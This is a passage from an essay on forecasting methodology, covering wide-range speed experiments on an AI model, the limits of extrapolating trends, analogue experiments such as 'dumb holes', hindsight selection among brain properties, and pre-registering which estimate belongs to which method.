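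The most direct way to answer the narrow-band objection is to widen the band with an experiment that changes the key variable. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how research output depends on thinking speed. It runs the same AI model at 20 speeds, spread evenly over a hundredfold range, and the results scatter by 0.2 powers of ten. The laboratory could then use the slope formula to estimate the exponent to within about 0.08. If that exponent held over a millionfold difference, the error would fall from 1.7 powers of ten to about 0.5, well below the causal model's 0.95.

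The exponent may not hold at higher speeds, but an experiment that covers a wide enough range of speeds can also show that. For the engineers who spend a tenth of their time waiting, the first doubling of speed raises output by 82%, while the doubling from 50 to 100 times the original speed raises it by only 8%. That drop is a clear reason not to extend the early trend to a million times the original speed.

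Experiments on a stand-in are harder to interpret. Physicists have built laboratory systems, nicknamed "dumb holes", that follow the same equations as their models of black holes. Some philosophers argue that detecting a predicted kind of radiation in such a system would be evidence that real black holes emit it. Others object that nobody knows whether those equations describe real black holes. Researchers who train small AI models to misbehave face a similar question about whether their results apply to larger models.

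The forecaster should also have made the prediction in advance. A brain has many measurable properties, such as its mass, power use and number of synapses, and with hindsight someone can pick the one that fits. If the true answer could lie anywhere across ten orders of magnitude, a single irrelevant property would come within a factor of two of it about 6% of the time. Someone who tries 20 such properties has a 71% chance of finding at least one that does.

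One correct prediction is still weak evidence. Suppose the causal model and the analogy from the millionfold example are both off by a factor of ten. The result favours the model because its estimate had a narrower stated margin of error, but only by odds of about 1.2 to 1. Ten such results would be needed to reach odds of about 8 to 1.

People also tend to judge methods unfairly. A commenter on *The Outside View's Domain* noticed that people blame a method they dislike when it gives a wrong answer, but blame the user when the method is their favourite. To prevent this, both sides would have to write down beforehand which estimate belongs to which method, how large an error each method allows, and what result would count against it.
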